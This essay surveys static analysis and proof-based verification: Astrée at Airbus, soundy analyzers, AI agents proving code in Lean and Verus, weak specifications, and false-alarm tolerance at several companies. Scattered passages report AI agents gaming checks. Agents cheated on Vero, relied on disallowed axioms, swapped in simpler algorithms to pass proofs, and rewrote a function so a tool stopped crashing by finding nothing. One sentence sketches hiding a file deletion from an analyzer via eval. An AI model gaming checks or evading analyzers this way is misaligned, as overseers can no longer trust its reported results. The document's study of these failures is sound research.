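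The program had 132,000 lines of C and about 10,000 global variables, and the team's earlier analyzer had raised 1,200 false alarms on it. Blanchet and colleagues reduced the alarms to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, by November 2003 Astrée had proved the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, also 132,000 lines, free of run-time errors in 1 hour 20 minutes on an ordinary PC. Cousot and colleagues later reported three programs with no false alarms, the largest of which had 400,000 lines and took just under 12 hours to analyze. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) reports that programs in this Airbus family have up to a million lines.

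The team achieved this by working backwards from false alarms. They chose a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm on it was false. They traced sample alarms back to the point where the analyzer had lost the information needed to rule them out. If an existing domain could express that information, they refined the operation or widening step that was too imprecise to keep it. Otherwise, they created a new domain. One loss of precision early in a program can cause many later alarms, so a single repair typically removed dozens or even hundreds.

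The analyzer needed a new domain to handle digital filters, which smooth the signals from sensors. In a typical filter, each output depends on the previous two. The possible pairs of successive outputs, plotted as points, form a region that rotates and shrinks slightly at each step. If the analyzer draws a box around the region, the corners of the rotated box stick out of the old one, so the analyzer keeps enlarging the box and never reaches a stable one. The same happens with an octagon. An ellipse of the right shape contains its own rotated image, so the analyzer uses the new domain to look for constraints of the form X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k, where X and Y are successive outputs and a and b come from the filter's code.

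The researchers refined Astrée on programs from this family, so their results are little evidence of how well it would work for other users. Delmas and Souyris provide a better test in *Astrée*, because they worked at Airbus and not on the Astrée team. They applied the tool to a control program of about 200,000 lines, and each run took about six hours. The first run produced 467 alarms, or about one for every 430 lines.

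Some of these alarms came from a small routine that the program used in many places. Each time a value passed through it, the analyzer's estimate of the value's range grew. An input between about −5,000 and 6,700 came out with a range some 200 times wider, and a second pass stretched that to every number the machine could represent. The Airbus engineers could not fix this themselves. The Astrée developers found that the analyzer was applying widening too often and added an option to apply it less frequently, which reduced the number of alarms to 327.

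Most of the remaining alarms concerned a function that looks up values in a table and divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. Neighbouring entries always differed by more than 1, so the division was safe. But Astrée had analyzed all the table positions together and so didn't track that the two entries were neighbours, which is essentially the same mistake as with x − x. The engineers added an instruction to analyze each position separately, and the total number of alarms fell to 11.

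At least two of the last 11 alarms were correct. In one case, the program checked two hardware readings, then read them again and divided by their sum. The readings could change after the check, so the sum could be zero. In the other case, which Souyris and Delmas describe in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, a constant was too large for its variable. Most compilers handle this as the programmer intended, but the C standard does not guarantee it.

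The engineers eventually got the count to zero. Making the analysis more precise had already removed the other 456 alarms, so at least 97% of the first run's alarms were false. Someone who judged Astrée by that run alone might well have given up on it.

The first of Airbus's two reasons for insisting on zero false alarms was the time needed to check them. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that, at a false alarm rate of 5%, ruling out errors by hand in a program of several hundred thousand lines would take several person-years. École Normale Supérieure says general-purpose analyzers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. This figure is close to a false positive rate, since it counts operations, and it comes from the makers of a specialised rival. Even a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations.

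The second reason was that one alarm can hide another. When Astrée reports a possible error, it analyzes the rest of the program as though the error had not happened, so ignoring a correct alarm can undo the guarantee for everything that follows. Delmas and Souyris give the example of a program that writes to position i of a four-item array, where i may be as high as 10, and then divides by x. Writing past the end of the array could overwrite x with zero. Astrée warns about the write but not the division, so a developer who wrongly dismisses the warning also misses the possible division by zero.

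### Why the Airbus result is hard to repeat

The flight-control programs suited Astrée unusually well. They used no dynamic memory allocation (requesting extra memory while running), so the analyzer could give each variable its own description. When a program creates objects while running, an analyzer usually has to use one description for many of them. The programs also had no recursion, in which a function calls itself. Astrée analyzes a function again at each place where the program calls it, so it would never finish analyzing a program with unlimited recursion.

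Tools had generated most of the code from engineers' diagrams, so the same few patterns recurred and a domain designed for one filter worked for many others. Every program repeated one cycle of reading the sensors, computing, and writing the outputs. The engineers told Astrée what range each input could take and how long a flight could last. In the program that Delmas and Souyris analyzed, the limit was 3.6 million cycles, which is ten hours at one cycle every 10 milliseconds. Astrée needed this limit to prove that a counter rising by at most one per cycle could not overflow, and so to avoid a false alarm.

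Automatic generation sometimes made the analysis harder, because generated code tends to store the result of a test in a true-or-false variable and use it much later. Astrée has to track combinations of these variables' values, and each extra variable can double the number of cases. Groups of up to 36 variables made the analysis far too slow, so Blanchet and colleagues capped the groups at three variables, which turned out to be enough.

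An online shop's software, by contrast, creates records of customers and orders while it runs, calls libraries that other companies wrote, accepts almost any kind of text, and runs until somebody restarts it. It also changes constantly. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program may make the analyzer too imprecise, and that the analyzer's developers then have to adapt it. Astrée had already begun to lose precision on another Airbus program, which moved data between formats and was at the edge of what Astrée was designed to analyze. One false alarm persisted until the developers improved how two of the domains exchanged information. A shop whose coding agents merge changes all day could not rely on that kind of support.

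Companies could have their agents write in a restricted style, which may be easier to impose on agents than on programmers. But most web software needs features that Astrée's subset of C excludes.

Frama-C, an open-source platform for analyzing C code developed mainly by the French research institutes CEA List and Inria, is meant for a wider range of programs. Its plug-in Eva (short for Evolved Value Analysis) uses abstract interpretation to over-approximate the values that each variable can hold at each point in the program. It raises an alarm wherever those values would allow an operation that the C standard leaves undefined. Eva writes each alarm into the program as a condition that must hold, such as "y is not 0". The user can then rerun Eva with more precise settings or pass the condition to another Frama-C plug-in that tries to prove it. If a library function's code is missing, Eva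 relies on a written description of what it does, and an incorrect description can hide a real flaw.

### Analyzers that are mostly sound

Many analyzers that their developers call sound leave out parts of the programming language. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015) coined the word "soundy" for them in *In Defense of Soundiness*. A soundy analyzer over-approximates most of the language but deliberately ignores some of what certain difficult features can do. Experts know which features these are, but other users often don't.

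Reflection in Java is a typical case. It lets a program choose which code to run by looking up a name during the run. Suppose the shop's invoice feature reads the name of an export format from a settings file and runs the class, or unit of code, with that name. The analyzer can determine only that some class will run. Smaragdakis, one of the manifesto's authors, describes the dilemma in a set of slides. To be sound, the analyzer would have to assume that any class might run, including code that deletes accounts or sends emails, and it could raise alarms about all of it. Analyzers usually ignore the call instead if they can't work out the name, so they may never examine the export code.

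Other language features cause similar trouble. The JavaScript function eval runs a piece of text as code, and many analyzers treat it as doing nothing unless they can determine the text in advance. Java programs can load extra code while running, or call native code, which is written in another language and which the analyzer typically does not examine. C programs can compute memory addresses by arithmetic, and an analyzer that ignores the effects will miss changes to other variables.

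Livshits and colleagues argue that these omissions are sensible engineering. Modelling every feature soundly usually makes the results too vague to use, and often too large to compute. An analyzer that misses a few things is still useful for searching code or finding some of its bugs. Their complaint is that papers tend to mention the omissions in passing or not at all, even though the omitted features are so common that the effect can be large. Few JavaScript programs above a certain size avoid eval entirely, so an analyzer that is "sound except for eval" may be sound for almost no real program. In a large Java application such as the programming tool Eclipse, ignoring reflection can leave most of the code out of the analysis.

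The manifesto is an opinion piece and does not measure how many flaws soundy analyzers miss. The experts consulted for it could not name a reliable survey of how often C and C++ programs use the dangerous features. It recommends comparing an analyzer's results with what programs do when they run, which would reveal at least some of the behaviour the analyzer leaves out.

"In Defense of Soundiness" lists security analysis among the uses that tolerate unsoundness. That is reasonable for finding honest mistakes, but much riskier when the author of the code may be hostile. An agent could hide a file deletion from a soundy analyzer by building the command as a string at run time and passing it to eval.

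Livshits and colleagues wrote that they knew of no sound whole-program analyzer for industrial-strength programs in a mainstream language. Astrée's analysis of Airbus's industrial software is consistent with this because Astrée handles only part of C, the mainstream language involved. Smaragdakis (2016) makes the general point that an analysis sound for a restricted version of a language is typically not sound for the full language.

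The pessimistic argument's link between soundness and false alarms is weaker if Livshits and colleagues are right that hardly any of the analyzers ordinary developers use are sound. In that case, a demand for soundness cannot be the main reason for those analyzers' false alarms. Google and Facebook, for example, gave up soundness in their own tools to get fewer alarms.

### Stating what a soundness claim covers

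DO-333, a standard for avionics software, defines a sound method as one that "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true" (quoted in Chapman, *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software*). Judging whether an analyzer meets this definition requires knowing which property it checks, for which programs, and under what assumptions.

For Astrée, the property is the absence of run-time errors, such as division by zero, together with any extra conditions the user writes into the program. Souyris and Delmas add that a program without run-time errors is not necessarily safe. It could still steer the aircraft the wrong way.

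Astrée can analyze only programs written in a subset of C. Cousot and colleagues list what this subset excludes, including dynamic memory allocation, unbounded recursion, backward jumps and the standard C libraries.

The assumptions are easy to overlook because many of them are in a configuration file. Engineers specify the range of each sensor reading and the maximum length of a flight, and Astrée uses these values without checking them. Delmas and Souyris also had to remove some functions written in assembly language or rewrite them in C, and they configured the tool to assume that the sine function always returns a value between −1 and 1. If a faulty sensor gives a reading outside its stated range, the proof no longer applies, even though the analysis was correct under its assumptions.

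A comparable claim for the online shop might be that an analyzer reports every place where a customer's text could reach a database query as a command, in Java code without reflection or native calls, if the libraries behave as described. A buyer could search the shop's code for reflection to find out whether the claim applies. It would be better if the tool checked this itself. The analyzer that Blanchet and colleagues describe gives an error message and rejects any construct it does not support. A soundy analyzer may skip a call to eval and continue, and if it raises no alarm, the user cannot tell that it skipped part of the program.

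## Requiring a proof with the code

An analyzer such as Astrée has to work out why a program is safe, and it raises a false alarm whenever it can't do so for a safe program. A company can instead require the program's author to supply a proof that it is safe. No program can find a proof for every correct program, but a proof checker only has to confirm that each step of a finished proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed list of rules.

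### Proof-carrying code

Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes a system that requires a proof with machine code from strangers. The user of the code first publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations a program may perform and the conditions for each, such as reading only certain parts of memory. A small tool then combines the policy and the program into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The code's author proves the formula and sends the proof with the code. The user recomputes the formula from the code that arrived and checks the proof against it. If the proof is valid, the user runs the program without further safety checks.

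The user doesn't have to trust the author on anything the policy covers, so the method works even if the author is hostile. Tampering with the code usually changes the formula, which makes the old proof invalid. If the proof is still valid, the altered code is safe too.

The code's author has to do all the difficult work. Necula and Lee, who applied the method to operating systems, said its main practical difficulty was generating the proofs.

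### What the author has to write

Dafny, Verus and Lean are languages for writing programs together with proofs. Verus adds proofs to Rust, and Lean is also popular with mathematicians. In all three, the author writes a specification, which usually consists of preconditions (what a function may assume about its input) and postconditions (what it must guarantee about its output). For a function that sorts a list of numbers, the postcondition could be that the output is in order and a rearrangement of the input.

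If the function has a loop, the author typically also supplies a loop invariant, a statement that stays true however often the loop repeats. This is what Astrée has to guess by widening. Take selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it into the next position from the left. After i rounds:

1. The first i numbers are in order.
2. None of them is larger than any number to their right.
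3. The list is a rearrangement of the input.

The checker confirms that the invariant holds before the first round, that each round preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition when the loop ends. Before the first round, i is 0 and the list is still the input, so all three parts hold. Each round then puts the smallest remaining number in the next position. By part 2, that number is at least as large as everything before it, so part 1 still holds. Nothing to its right is smaller, so part 2 still holds. The swap only rearranges the list, so part 3 still holds. When i reaches the length of the list, the whole list is in order.

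If the author leaves out part 2, the program is still correct, but the checker can no longer confirm that the next number belongs after the earlier ones, so it rejects the program.

In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver does most of the proving, and the author adds hints where it gets stuck. In Lean, the author writes the proof using commands called tactics, and a small program called the kernel checks the resulting proof.

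### Rejections that nobody has to read

Rejecting a correct program because its proof is incomplete is a false alarm. But an AI agent that wrote the program can read the error message, add the missing line to the proof and try again.

*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for such a process. The team, from the Rust verification company Asymptotic, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the code and specifications for 1,007 competitive-programming problems, translated into 1,325 Lean theorems. The model eventually proved all of the theorems. The official check accepted 944 of the proofs at the first attempt, and the rest took up to seven attempts. That makes roughly 600 rejected proofs, all for programs that did meet their specifications, not counting the many drafts that the agents tested on their own. A person spending ten minutes on each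 of these false alarms would have needed about 100 hours. The agents finished the whole job in about 35 hours for $1,792, with a median of $1.20 per proof.

So a sound checker can raise hundreds of false alarms without people learning to ignore it, because they get involved only when the agent gives up. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) gave their system, EasyProver, 30 minutes for each of 2,000 harder statements about Rust programs. It proved 1,054 and left almost all the others unresolved. For each unresolved statement, someone would have to find out whether the program is wrong, the specification is wrong, or the proof is just hard to find.

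EasyProver also tries to prove that the program violates the statement. When it succeeds, the alarm cannot be false, although the fault may lie in the specification. On NTP4VC, a set of 600 proof tasks from existing verification projects, it found 588 proofs and 9 refutations, leaving three tasks open.

Requiring a proof can also make the program itself worse. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found five cases in which an agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler one. The agents proved all 250 specifications for their own versions, compared with 201 for the originals, but the new code was less efficient.

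### How well AI systems write verified code

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, use "vericoding" for the task of writing both code and proof from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications and usually gave each model five attempts per task, providing the checker's error messages between attempts. Counting a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, the success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language reached 68%, 31% and 18%. Dafny's solver does much of the proving automatically, while Lean requires explicit proofs, and the Lean in the models' training data was mostly mathematics. *AlgoVeri*, a benchmark of 77 classical algorithms, found the same ranking of languages, with frontier models reaching 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean.

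Those scores are now out of date. By October 2026, EasyProver, running Claude Fable 5 without extra training, had resolved all 77 AlgoVeri tasks in Lean by proof or refutation. It also resolved all 189 tasks in Verina, another Lean benchmark. EasyProver only had to supply proofs for existing code, which is easier than vericoding, but proofs had been the bottleneck.

Serbanuta and colleagues took their problems from *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark published in May. The best model at the time, GPT-5.5, proved only 13.95% of them in Verus, with one attempt at each. To see what had changed, Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. Retrying improved the results more than the newer model did. Opus 5.5 might have seen the published Verus proofs in training, though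 no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before.

Larger programs are harder. Vero consists of 43 multi-file projects in Lean, and an agent has to write the code and prove every specification. GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects, and no agent completed ten of the projects. Ye and colleagues found that the unproved specifications tended to depend on the same few missing invariants, so more separate attempts at each one wouldn't have helped. Their August test used models a generation older than Opus 5.5 and gave them 90 minutes per project, so current agents would probably do better.

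More recently, EasyProver proved 53% of the harder Rust statements. The programs are short, but the proofs have to cover details such as numbers that overflow their storage. The success rate ranged from 84% for statements about edge cases to 31% for explicit contracts.

### The specification gap

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, which may differ from what the user wanted. Even sorting is easy to specify badly:

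| Postcondition | A wrong program that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order. | Return an empty list. |
| It also has the same length as the input. | Return that many zeros. |
| It also contains only numbers from the input. | Repeat the input's first number. |
| It is in order and is a rearrangement of the input. | None |

The last specification allows exactly one output for a list of numbers. But if the shop sorts orders by date, the specification doesn't determine which of two orders from the same day comes first. It also doesn't limit how long the sorting may take.

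An AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved it correct. According to AI Engineer (2026), the work took about a week and produced 32,000 lines of proof. The plain-language requirement was that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The theorem in de Moura's *Lean* (2026), a talk by Lean's chief architect, covers only inputs smaller than one gibibyte. The theorem would also hold for a compressor that returned its input unchanged. The converted library also passed zlib's test suite, which is better evidence that it compresses data.

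For the invoice feature, an agent might write the postcondition "return the invoice with the requested number". The flawed code satisfies this postcondition, so the agent could ship it with a valid proof. To add the missing ownership rule, the agent would need answers that only the shop can give, such as whether support staff may also see invoices.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how weak AI-written specifications can be. They reran an earlier system for writing verified Python, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, on HumanEval, a set of simple coding problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition at all. For these, Dafny had checked little more than that the code was well formed and would stop. The example prompt, which came from the earlier system, had no postcondition either, so the missing postconditions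 reflect the set-up more than the model.

Their own system requires each verified part of a program to have at least one postcondition that refers to a separate specification, but it still certified some incorrect programs. On two sets of Rust problems, 11% and 15% of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests, although errors in translation or in the tests could account for some of these failures. Of 1,316 programs that passed both the proof check and the tests, only 535 also passed *VeriContest*'s checks on the specification itself. As an example of a weak specification, Vempaty and colleagues give one for finding the largest number in a list that requires only a result of at least zero. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it.

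People write bad specifications too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a Lean benchmark with 161 human-written specifications. They found that 80 were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. The best agent wrote valid specifications for nearly all the problems, though validity was mostly judged by the agents themselves. In 13 further cases, the problem description had more than one defensible reading, and a proof cannot show which one the user meant.

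Some weak specifications are easy to catch by testing whether they reject wrong answers, as *VeriContest* does. An empty list as the answer for 3, 1, 2 would show that the first postcondition in the table is too weak, but someone has to think of including that test. Vero lets agents prove that no program could satisfy a specification, which finds contradictions but not missing requirements. Ganguly and colleagues have a separate agent write each statement before the prover sees it, so that the prover can't choose an easy one. If both agents run on the same model, they may still overlook the same requirement.

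### What the proof takes for granted

A proof about a Lean translation applies to the original Rust program only if the translation is faithful. Serbanuta and colleagues ran 105 of their translated programs on 19,555 test cases and got the same output as the Rust versions every time, but for 27 problems they had to rewrite part of the code or specification before it would translate. The proof also doesn't cover the compiler, the operating system or the hardware.

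The checker itself could have a bug. Lean keeps this risk small because only the kernel has to be correct, and a presentation from Lean (2026) lists several independent versions of the kernel that can check the same proof. Verus relies on its solver's result, and Serbanuta and colleagues note that this result cannot be checked outside Verus.

A proof can also rest on an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and a false axiom can make anything provable. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), an agent solved all 100 tasks in a benchmark under its own rules, but only 88 once proofs that used disallowed axioms were excluded.

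Agents sometimes exploit such gaps. For 14% of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to prove in Vero, the grader rejected its work as cheating. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max and Thomas have bet $256 on a conjecture about a bug that would let Lean accept a false theorem. Max, who is betting in favour, expects companies to train AI systems heavily on theorem proving and argues that such training consistently produces models that cheat.

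### Is most software worth specifying?

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, in *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, expects AI to make proofs far cheaper. He also argues that generating code saves little time if people must then review it by hand, and that they could use proven code without looking at it. AI systems tend to produce plausible nonsense, but this matters less here because the proof checker rejects it. The results from 2026 support Kleppmann's prediction that proofs will become cheaper. Some companies already verify important components. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) cites Amazon Web Services, which uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what.

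Sceptics reply that most software has no specification worth proving code against. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, describes old codebases whose requirements exist only in outdated documents or in people's heads. It also describes a developer who asked Claude to fix a crash in a tool that detects copied code. Claude rewrote a function that looked risky, which stopped the crash but also stopped the tool from finding anything. Two files whose names differed only in capitalisation had caused the crash. A proof that the new version never crashed would not have helped, because the tool's empty output was as useless as the sorting function's empty list. Trail of Bits still wants formal verification for AI-written code, along with better ways to record what the code is supposed to do.

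Someone still has to read the specification of proven code, so Kleppmann's claim that nobody would need to look at the code is too strong. Reading the specification instead of the code saves time when the specification is much shorter, as with sorting or compression. For a checkout page, a full specification might be as long as the program and change just as often. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their results carry over to customers' code, for which someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

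But a company doesn't need a full specification to benefit from proofs. Necula's policy covered only safe use of memory and data, and the same policy could apply to many programs. An online shop could require a proof that no page ever shows one customer's data to another. It would write that rule only once, including any exceptions for support staff, and the rule would catch the flaw in the invoice feature.

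## How many false alarms developers tolerate

An AI agent can retry a rejected proof, but people are less patient. The third step of the pessimistic argument is that developers start to ignore checkers that raise too many false alarms. Several software companies have reported on this, and some have stated the highest share of false alarms they consider acceptable. But in these reports, some developers ignored alarms that were mostly correct, and others worked through alarms that were mostly false.

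### Alarms that nobody acts on

People who build analyzers consider a report a false alarm if it is incorrect, but developers apply the term to any report they didn't want to see, according to *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015), a paper about the platform that runs Google's static analyzers. Google adopted the developers' view and counts "effective false positives", meaning alarms after which the developer took no positive action.

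Under this definition, a correct alarm can count as a false positive. Guava, Google's Java library, has a function that inserts values into a message wherever the text contains the placeholder %s. Similar functions elsewhere also accept %d for whole numbers, but this one doesn't. Suppose a developer writes a message with one %s and one %d and supplies two values. The analyzer correctly warns that there is one value too many, but the developer counts two placeholders and concludes that the analyzer is broken. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) reports that the team received about one such complaint a week, and that the analyzer was right every time.

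A false alarm is not an effective false positive if the developer takes positive action in response. Google's book on software engineering gives the example of a Java table that stores pairs of keys and values. Its "contains" method searches the values, but programmers often call it when they want to search the keys, so an analyzer flags the call. If the developer did want to search the values, the alarm is false. But she may still take positive action by switching to "containsValue", which does the same thing under a clearer name.

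The measure helps a team judge whether its tool leads people to improve their code, but it is a poor guide to whether the tool is right. Suppose an analyzer had reported the missing ownership check in the online shop's invoice feature, and the developer had dismissed the alarm because she couldn't imagine a customer changing the number in the web address. Her dismissal would count against the tool as much as the false alarm about the database query. The tool's owners could improve its score by removing the analyzer's check for this bug. The score also improves when an alarm leads developers to make the code worse. Google warns that a developer who responds to an alarm about unused code by adding a call to it may cause untested code to run.

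Researchers cannot use the rate of effective false positives to test whether false alarms cause developers to ignore a tool. An ignored alarm is an effective false positive by definition, so a tool with many ignored alarms will always have many effective false positives. To test the cause, someone would need to judge whether the alarms were correct, independently of how developers responded to them.

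Google can't observe every response, so it relies on clicks. Each alarm in its code review tool has a "Not useful" button, a "Please fix" button for the reviewer and, if the analyzer suggests a fix, a button that applies it. Sadowski and colleagues define:

not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks)

This formula leaves out alarms that nobody clicks on. If developers see 1,000 alarms, click "Please fix" on 95 and "Not useful" on 5, and skip the other 900, the rate is 5%. The rate can also be too high, because many developers fix the problem in their own editor before a reviewer clicks anything. When Sadowski and colleagues wrote, Google couldn't measure how many alarms developers had looked at. Their reported overall rate of about 5% for 2014 is therefore better evidence of how often alarms annoyed people than of how often people ignored them.

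Researchers outside Google have the same difficulty. *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025) labels a warning "non-actionable" if developers never addressed it, but notes that some developers may not have known about the warning because they may not use the analyzers.

### Where the limits come from

Christakis and Bird (2016) invited 2,000 Microsoft developers to take a survey for *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* and received 375 responses. In one question, they asked for the largest acceptable "false positive rate", by which they meant the share of alarms that are false.

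| False alarm share | Developers who would accept it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90% |
| 15% | 47% |
| 20% | 24% |

Christakis and Bird advise designers to keep the false alarm rate below 15–20%. By their figures, though, half of developers say they would not tolerate a rate as high as 15%.

The false alarms developers say they would tolerate may differ from what makes them stop using an analyzer. Only 9% of the respondents, about 34 people, had used analyzers and then stopped. Their three main reasons were that their team no longer required one, they couldn't find one that suited them, and they had moved to a team or company that didn't use one. Some did have false alarms in mind, and one developer wrote of a team's analyzer that "so many people ignore it because it can have a lot of false positives". But team policy seems to have mattered at least as much.

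Developers in the survey were more tolerant of false alarms than their complaints suggest. They ranked "too many false positives" third among 15 problems and "misses too many issues" near the bottom. But when they had to choose, 49.3% preferred fewer false alarms even if the tool missed some real flaws, and 50.7% preferred to find more flaws and put up with the false alarms. One likely reason for the difference is that a developer sees every false alarm but rarely learns what the tool missed.

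By 2010, Coverity, which sells a static analyzer, had found in its own experience that a false alarm share above 30% easily caused trouble. Users began to ignore the tool, and correct alarms got lost among the false ones. As users lost trust, they were quicker to call a complicated but correct alarm false, which reduced their trust further. Even correct alarms could start this cycle if users didn't understand them. Coverity aimed to keep the false alarm share of its established checks below 20%, and it usually accepted more missed flaws to get there. Christakis and Bird cite this target in support of their own.

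People tended to dismiss Coverity's tool if roughly the first three alarms were false. If each alarm were false independently of the others, fewer than 1% of users would start with three false alarms in a row at a false alarm share of 20%. That would rise to about 3% of users at a share of 30%, and 44% at a share of 76%. But false alarms tend to cluster, as those on Airbus's control program did, so a tool with an acceptable average can still produce several false alarms at the start.

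Google allows up to 10% effective false positives for alarms that appear during code review. An analyzer goes on probation if its not-useful rate reaches 10%, and the platform's team may switch it off immediately if the rate exceeds 25%. According to a footnote in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, the paper's first author initially chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", but it seems to satisfy developers and matches the cutoff at other companies. Sadowski and colleagues name Coverity as one of those companies, although Coverity's stated target in 2010 was 20%.

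The usual limits of 10%, 20% and 30% come from one person's guess, a company's target and the experience of people selling a product. None comes from an experiment that gave similar developers the same tool with different shares of false alarms. There may well be no sharp threshold, with developers becoming gradually less willing to look at warnings as the share of false alarms rises.

*On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026), a review of research on security analyzers, found that more than two-thirds of the papers reported developers complaining about false alarms. Nearly twice as many papers mentioned false alarms as mentioned poor output, the next most common complaint. These counts show how often researchers hear or repeat the complaint, but not how many false alarms it takes before a developer ignores a correct warning.

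### Correct alarms that people ignored

Developers also ignore alarms for reasons that have little to do with whether the alarms are false. Google learned this when it tried three times to introduce FindBugs, a Java analyzer from the University of Maryland.

In 2006, Google began running FindBugs every night on its whole codebase and listing the results on a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the dashboard. The dashboard was outside their usual work, and new alarms were hard to tell from old ones.

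Next, a small team sorted the alarms by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 alarms, filed bug reports for 1,746 of them and fixed 640, so at least 1,100 of the reported alarms didn't lead to a fix. Google concluded that many of the bugs were real but not important enough to repair.

In the third attempt, Google showed the alarms in code review as comments on the proposed change. FindBugs sometimes presented old alarms as new. Developers could also filter the results individually, so colleagues working on the same code saw different alarms. Google ended the experiment in 2011, when it replaced its code review tool, and partly blamed effective false positives for developers' loss of confidence. In 2014, 35 developers at Google used the command-line version of FindBugs, 20 of them only once.

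Facebook had more success with code review. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes how the company introduced Infer, an analyzer that looks for crashes and other errors. At first, Infer ran every night on Facebook's Android code. The team that built it reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 alarms to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The team believed that fewer than 20% of Infer's alarms were false, yet developers fixed almost none of the flaws. Then the team had Infer comment on code changes during review, and the fix rate rose to over 70%.

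Facebook's developers offered two explanations. First, an alarm about old code interrupts their current work, and they have to recall how that code works before they can judge the alarm, whereas during review they already have the code in mind. Second, an alarm from the nightly list might concern code the recipient had never worked on, while an alarm during review usually goes to the person who just wrote the line.

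This is the best evidence that false alarms aren't the only reason developers ignore alarms, because the analyzer and its estimated share of false alarms stayed the same. If the estimate was right, at least 16 of every 20 alarms on the nightly list were correct, and developers ignored them anyway. But there was very little data from before the switch to review comments, and several things changed at once. The nightly run covered the whole codebase, while Infer's review comments normally covered only problems that the code change had introduced. Colleagues could also see whether the author had dealt with the alarms raised in review. The comparison can't separate the effect of timing from the effects of newer code and colleagues' scrutiny.

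Alarms about old code may also be less important. Google surveyed developers about errors that one of its compiler checks had found. Developers who met the error while compiling new code called it a "real problem" 74% of the time, compared with 21% for those who received a fix for the same kind of error in code already checked in. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* attributes the gap to testing and review, which have usually caught the seriously harmful errors by the time code is in use. The company can live with most of the errors that remain, so it may be reasonable for developers to ignore a list of old alarms.

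Her decision also depends on how much work the fix takes. Before Google turns a check into a compiler error, a team fixes every existing instance of the problem in the codebase and sends the fixes to the code's owners. Approving a fix is much less work than writing one, and the owners eventually approved them all. In a survey of people who received a fix, 57% were happy about it, 41% were neutral and 2% objected. These checks were different from the ones in the 2009 backlog, so the results aren't directly comparable.

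Coverity's customers with more than about 1,000 alarms typically recorded the existing ones and fixed only new ones. One good reason to leave the old alarms alone is that changing code that has run for years can break it.

Developers aren't always good judges of which flaws matter, though. Christakis and Bird examined 256 serious incidents that had required an engineer to step in, across 17 Microsoft services. Reliability errors caused 65% of them, but developers in the survey had ranked reliability only ninth among the kinds of problem they wanted analyzers to find. A company that removes every check its developers dismiss could remove the checks for the flaws that cause most of its serious incidents.

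### Alarms that people misunderstood

Google rewrote the alarm's message for the Guava function to explain that the function accepts only the %s placeholder. The complaints stopped, and effective false positives fell even though the analysis was only as accurate as before. Sadowski and colleagues report that misread wording caused 75% of the bug reports developers filed against another analyzer, and that its owners resolved them by editing the message or linking to an explanation.

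Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013). Sixteen worked at one large company, and four were graduate students with industry experience. All of them thought analyzers were worth using, but 19 complained that the results didn't explain well enough what was wrong, why it mattered or what to do about it. Fourteen complained about the tools' output, a category that included false alarms, too many warnings and poor presentation. Some said false alarms and long lists of warnings would bother them less if the presentation were better.

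The interviews help explain why people abandon analyzers, but they can't show how common each reason is. Johnson and colleagues note that their 20 participants may not represent developers in general and had all used such tools before. They don't report how many false alarms participants would accept. In Christakis and Bird's larger survey, "bad warning messages" ranked just above "too many false positives". The top complaint was that tools came with the wrong checks switched on, such as rules about variable names, which can produce correct alarms that developers still don't want.

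Coverity dropped some of its checks because users misunderstood the results. For many years it didn't report concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. Its analyzer could find them fairly easily, but many users couldn't follow the explanations. The company was willing to use very sophisticated methods to suppress false alarms, because users never see the alarms a tool removes. It was much more cautious about using such methods to raise alarms, because users then had to retrace the reasoning.

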